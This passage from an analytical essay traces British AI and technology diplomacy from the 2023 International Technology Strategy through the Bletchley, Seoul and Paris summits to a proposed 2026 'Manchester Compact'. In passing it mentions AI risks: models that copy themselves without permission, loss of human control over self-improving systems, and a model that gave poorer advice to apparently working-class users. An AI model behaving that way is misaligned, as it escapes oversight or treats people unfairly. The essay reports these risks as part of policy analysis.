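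The current scheme seems to be the same idea with a slightly different name. R4D (2026), an American development organisation, runs a helpdesk for the FCDO's "Technology Community of Expertise". A pilot from January to March 2026 included mapping countries' AI industries, and the helpdesk is due to continue until March 2027. British embassies send in requests, and specialists write short studies, run workshops or advise on matters such as AI governance and standards. R4D's *Open Call for Institutional Partners to join the TCoE Helpdesk Network* (2026) states that joining does not guarantee organisations any work. The helpdesk could be very useful to a ministry drafting its first AI policy, but it is hardly an alternative to a Chinese company's offer to build and finance a telecoms network. To provide one, Britain would have to rely on its development bank.

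The OECD Global Forum on Technology held its first event in Paris in June 2023, and in 2026 Malhotra described Britain as one of its leading members. The forum mattered less for AI than its place among the ten actions might suggest, because it began with immersive technologies, quantum technologies and synthetic biology, while other parts of the OECD dealt with AI.

Ministers also promised an implementation plan covering all departments, which was to draw on talks with priority countries. They did not say they would publish it, and the UK government's *UK International Technology Strategy* (2023), the official web page for the paper, contains only the strategy itself. Officials may have written a plan for internal use. Without a published plan, outsiders have no list of deadlines or responsible departments against which to judge the ten actions.

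### Technology diplomacy since 2025

In its Science and Technology Framework of April 2025, the Labour government kept the four principles that technology should be "open, responsible, secure, and resilient". It also added support for the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. It did not write a new international technology strategy.

In his *Foreign Secretary Speech* in Singapore in July 2025, David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, said that no country except the United States and China was big enough to develop every capability it needed alone. He therefore wanted "more AI diplomacy within a perimeter of values", in which partners would align standards and share tools. The American relationship would be the foundation, and Britain would also work with the European Union on AI in foreign policy and security, with India on critical technologies, and with south-east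 Asia. He spent much of the speech on how diplomats could use AI themselves, for example to spot a crisis early or test a policy before announcing it.

Two months later, on 18 September, Starmer and Donald Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit. The deal is a memorandum of understanding covering AI, quantum technologies and nuclear energy, and is not legally binding. On AI, the two governments agreed to cooperate on research, promote exports and have Britain's AI Security Institute work with its American counterpart, including on ways to measure what advanced models can do. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time.

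In December 2025 the United States paused work on the deal because of disagreements over trade. Vallance told MPs in March 2026 that the American relationship was "not straightforward at the moment" because science had become tied up with trade negotiations. He also explained more clearly than ministers had in 2023 how Britain should apply "own, collaborate, access". He said Britain meant to own quantum computing and fusion, but could not fully own AI, so it would have to collaborate and work out which parts it must have at home.

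That dependence soon looked more serious, when the American government stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) afterwards, on 7 July. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that the committee wanted an "over-arching plan" for technological sovereignty. Onwurah presented the report to the Commons two days later and said the American decision had proved that there was "a kill switch", in a statement reproduced by Beyond the Vote.

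The committee called the government's approach to international scientific agreements "opportunistic". It found that ministers had no coherent framework setting out which partners and technologies took priority, or what each partnership should achieve. It thought "own, collaborate, access" a useful starting point, but said the government applied it at too high a level to guide decisions. The MPs asked for a published science diplomacy strategy with clear criteria for choosing partners, and separate approaches to the United States, the EU, the Commonwealth, other middle powers, and competitors such as Russia and China.

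## From the 2023 papers to the AI summits

Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023, four months after the Technology Strategy came out, and Cleverly used it to chair the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July. Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2023) described the meeting as one of the main events of the presidency. The speakers due to brief the Council were António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), James Kariuki, Britain's deputy permanent representative to the UN, explained the choice of topic by saying he wanted to promote the safe use of AI through "inclusive international cooperation", a phrase close to the Technology Strategy's "inclusive international dialogue".

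In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly told the Council that Britain's vision rested on "4 irreducible principles", which were the four from the Technology Strategy, in the same order and much the same words. In March the UK government had wanted technology to be "consistent with the rule of law and human rights", and in July Cleverly asked exactly that of AI. Both texts also contain the phrase "safe and predictable" and the prediction that AI's biggest effects are "still to come". Whoever drafted the speech was probably working from the Technology Strategy.

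Cleverly dropped the contest between authoritarian and liberal values, which was tactful with Chinese and Russian diplomats present, but kept the line about freedom and democracy. He added dangers relevant to the Council, such as AI's effect on nuclear deterrence and the possibility that it could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. He named about eight organisations as partners, including the OECD, but did not mention the OECD's Global Forum on Technology, which ministers had promised in March to champion. Instead he told the Council that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn.

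Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* reported that the Russian ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Security Council should discuss AI at all. Russia preferred several years of scientific discussion in specialised bodies.

The speech is the clearest example of a British minister using the Technology Strategy in later AI diplomacy, though Sunak had already announced the summit.

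### How the Bletchley summit came about

The idea of a British AI summit predated both 2023 papers. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), traces it to a House of Lords committee report of April 2018. The committee proposed a London summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held by the end of 2019, but it did not take place.

In late March 2023, about a week after the Technology Strategy, Sunak's government published a white paper on AI regulation. Ministers called specific regulatory action on foundation models "premature". Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Hogarth, whom Sunak would soon put in charge of the taskforce, signed it.

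On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The joint statement, published in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), shows that Chloe Smith attended as Technology Secretary. She was covering Donelan's maternity leave. Ritchie and colleagues, citing press reporting, say the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. On 30 May all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

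TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a more vivid account, based on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his guests by asking about the risks of AI, and in particular why they had signed a declaration likening it to nuclear war. The dates do not quite fit, because the Center for AI Safety released the statement six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known of it in advance, or the sources may have merged two conversations. The sources also said that Sunak invited the executives to the summit during the same day's talks. If so, he had already decided by late May to hold it.

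Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he compared it to the COP meetings on climate change and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. The United States sent its Vice-President, Kamala Harris, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

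Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, described its results to MPs a week later in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). All the governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which he said created no formal obligations. They had also agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, loosely inspired by the UN's climate panel, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Nine AI companies had promised to let a smaller group of governments test new models for extreme risks before release. South Korea and France had agreed to host further summits.

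### The declaration beside the Technology Strategy

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to sustain "an inclusive global dialogue" on AI, which is almost the phrase used in the last of the Technology Strategy's five AI priorities. In March, British ministers had wanted to steer AI in a "human-aligned direction", and at Bletchley the signatories worried about problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The UK government had also promised in the strategy to "pursue a common global cause" on general AI systems. A joint declaration by the United States, China and 26 other countries was about as close to that as anyone could have expected within eight months.

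The Technology Strategy had described general AI systems as something that might emerge later. The summit's focus was slightly different: "frontier AI", the strongest models that companies already had or were about to release. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* observed that the British hosts limited the summit's scope to the safety of foundation models at the research frontier. Clifford told MPs that, before drafting began, governments had disagreed about what frontier AI was.

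The language about AI's dangers became milder. Ministers had written of "existential risks" in March. In October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". The final Bletchley Declaration refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not mention human extinction.

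The declaration leaves out most of the Technology Strategy's other ideas about AI. It does not include the four principles as a set or mention the struggle between democracies and autocracies. The two documents do overlap in a few places, but some of this may be coincidence, because "inclusive" is a common word in diplomacy and AI researchers had been using "alignment" for years.

### The invitation to China

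Some Conservatives wanted Sunak to exclude China from the AI summit. Liz Truss, his predecessor as Prime Minister, wrote to him in October 2023 asking him to withdraw its invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool for state control and national security, and that Britain should work on the technology with its allies. Her argument was consistent with much of the Technology Strategy, in which ministers had promised to reject the use of AI to support authoritarianism.

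Sunak's team thought that an agreement without China would mean much less. Clifford told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on Chinese technology, that an international conversation about governing AI would not have been credible unless Britain at least invited the Chinese. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that leaving China out would do nothing to slow its development of AI. He also assumed that Sunak had obtained American consent.

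The organisers were not sure that China would come. When Clifford went to Beijing, he found he was "pushing on an open door". Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI showed him a list of dangers much like the ones Western researchers discussed, including AI systems that copy themselves without permission. He thought the timing helped, because American limits on chip exports seemed to be working and the Chinese felt they were behind. He doubted that Britain could have got even the declaration six months later, when Chinese companies were more confident.

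The British dealt with the objection partly through the summit's timetable. China took part fully in the first day. On the second, Donelan chaired a session where ministers from all 28 countries, including China, agreed on the scientific report, while Sunak met only "like-minded" governments and the companies to discuss testing. Clifford told MPs that this did not reflect a quarrel. He said that Western AI companies did not serve customers in China, that Chinese ones did not serve customers outside it, and that Britain had no security cooperation with Beijing that would allow joint tests. He described the result to ChinaTalk as a thin global layer with a thicker Western one inside it.

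Under that arrangement, Britain would discuss the risks with everyone but share sensitive work only with allies. No one offered a better way to reconcile the Technology Strategy's promises of an inclusive dialogue and a contest of values. The Refresh's policy of engaging with China while protecting British security allowed for this approach. But neither paper worked out the division, and Clifford's account suggests that the organisers devised it while planning the summit.

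### A plan or an improvisation?

In March, ministers said they would start an international dialogue on the risks of advanced AI, the Technology Strategy's fifth AI priority, and they did so at the November summit. The legal scholar Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, describes Britain's leading role in AI safety as "in line with" the strategy. Her phrase accurately describes the agreement between the policy and the strategy without implying that one caused the other.

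The UK government announced the summit on 7 June 2023 in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. To explain it, officials cited a warning from experts the week before, Sunak's meeting with the heads of three AI companies, and discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. They also mentioned the £100 million taskforce and the government's "blueprint" for responsible AI, apparently the white paper. They did not mention the eleven-week-old Technology Strategy, although the two departments that sponsored it would have gained most from presenting the summit as their plan.

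Clifford told MPs that Sunak decided on the summit "in the summer" because of the state of the technology. He said that existing models had surprised even the people who built them, that companies were about to spend ten to a hundred times as much on the next generation, and that nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. He told ChinaTalk that much of what happened in 2023 came from Sunak's belief that there was limited time to act and that Britain was small and nimble enough to do so.

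The preparations look improvised too. Sunak chose both of his representatives from outside the usual official ranks. Clifford came from business, and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave, came from a fellowship at Oxford. Clifford worked on the summit for about ten weeks. He admitted to MPs that in the summer the team would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. A week before the event, Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* described a "turbulent" run-up, with critics attacking the short guest list and the focus on doom. If the government had been carrying out a plan from March, it would probably have begun sooner, and it would have had a reason to use the OECD forum it had already chosen.

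Ministers' views also changed during those months. In June 2023, *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023) noted that the government had begun telling journalists it would take a tougher line than in the white paper. This change, so soon after the Technology Strategy was published, suggests that the strategy's half-sentence on existential risk was not settled policy.

The view that the summit was improvised is therefore the stronger one, at least for explaining why it was held and why it happened in 2023. GPT-4 and the warnings from researchers and company heads would probably have led Sunak to hold a summit even without Cleverly and Donelan's International Technology Strategy. The strategy seems much less likely to have led to one on its own.

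The Technology Strategy still matters because it shows that officials were thinking about general AI and its risks before the open letters appeared. The worry went back further. A former adviser in Boris Johnson's Downing Street wrote in The Spectator Australia (2023) that his team used to speak to AI researchers and grew increasingly concerned by what they heard. The strategy and the summit may both have come from this older concern. Clifford also praised how much DSIT's officials knew about AI when he arrived. Sunak could improvise quickly because some people in government already understood the subject.

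### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain and South Korea jointly chaired the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Governments there called for interoperable national rules on AI, a long-standing British aim that the Technology Strategy had placed under its "open" principle. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the Seoul Declaration. But sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made voluntary commitments to assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models.

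The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and Britain and the United States refused. Starmer's spokesman said that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. He denied that Britain was following the United States, and noted that it had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cyber security.

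Rachovitsa is unconvinced by the stated reasons and sees Paris as the start of a "sharp turn" in which Britain moved away from AI safety to match Washington's new priorities. The reasons are at least consistent with British policy in 2023, since Sunak's summit had concentrated on dangerous capabilities and the Paris statement said little about them. But refusing to sign was awkward for a country that had promised to start an inclusive dialogue. China, which Britain had persuaded to sign at Bletchley, signed the Paris statement too.

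Her case is stronger on the renaming of the AI Safety Institute a few days later. Ministers said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025), and Hogarth insisted that it had focused on security from the start. Yet Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, and the institute's researchers had shown the Bletchley delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. The Technology Strategy had also listed algorithmic bias among the problems that international standards should address, so Starmer's government dropped part of the 2023 approach.

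The summits were also changing, and Britain, which had started the series, could not keep it on the subject of safety. Clifford had told MPs that South Korea and France agreed to host on the understanding that theirs would be AI safety summits. But the French called theirs the AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to the list of hosts in *AI Safety Summit 2023* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027. These wider agendas suited countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere. Martin had warned after Bletchley that governments such as those of India, Brazil and Nigeria would not simply join what looked like an Anglo-American discussion.

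### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that humans must always keep control of AI. He was worried that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". As set out in the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

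- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI serves the public, for example through science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

These focus more on what developers must do, and less on political values, than the four principles of 2023 did. The first is close to the "human-aligned direction" ministers had hoped for in the Technology Strategy. The second and third go further, because a government can verify an independent check, whereas few would admit to opposing "responsible" AI. Burnham did say that "elected governments" must shape the technology's future, but Chinese negotiators are unlikely to accept that phrase.

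Two days before he spoke, Prime Minister Burnham had talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he planned to call the head of OpenAI. Sunak had met the same three people in May 2023. Unlike Sunak then, Burnham could also draw on a government body with its own evidence, the AI Security Institute. He asked it to publish the letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks.

Burnham wants the institute to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The institute is well qualified to do this. CEPA, an American think tank, credits it with agreements to evaluate frontier models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release. But it relies on the companies to grant access voluntarily. TIME reported that British officials asked the companies in 2023 for their models' weights, the numbers that make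 up a trained model, and dropped the request when the companies refused. If governments adopted a standard that requires independent checks, companies would be expected to allow them.

Getting G20 members to agree will be difficult because the G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States has been moving away from this kind of agreement. It refused to sign the Paris summit declaration and, as Rachovitsa notes, stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes. It also prefers to talk about "demonstrable" risks, and loss of control over a self-improving system is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The Trump administration made lighter regulation a theme of its G20 presidency in 2026.

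In July 2025 China's Premier, Li Qiang, put forward a rival plan, proposing a world organisation for cooperation on AI that China wants to host in Shanghai. China might sign a general statement about human control, as it signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it seems less likely to let outside experts examine its companies' models. In 2023 Clifford thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as the West, although he hoped their standards might become more alike. He also believed that a technical gap had made Beijing willing to talk, and that gap has since narrowed.

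The choice of the G20 fits the Refresh better than the Technology Strategy. In the Refresh, Sunak's government valued the G20 as a forum that includes Britain's rivals, while in the Technology Strategy it preferred a forum for like-minded countries. Burnham avoids the argument over whether to invite China, because it is already a G20 member, but he cannot choose the guests as Sunak did. Russia, which was not at Bletchley and had questioned the Security Council's right to discuss AI, will also have a seat in the Manchester negotiations.

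Burnham may also face the complaint that Labour made against Sunak. Ritchie and colleagues recount that after Bletchley, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, attacked Sunak for refusing to hurry and called for binding requirements on companies developing powerful AI. The only bill in Burnham's announcement of 30 November is a cyber security bill, which sets rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers but not for the development of AI models.
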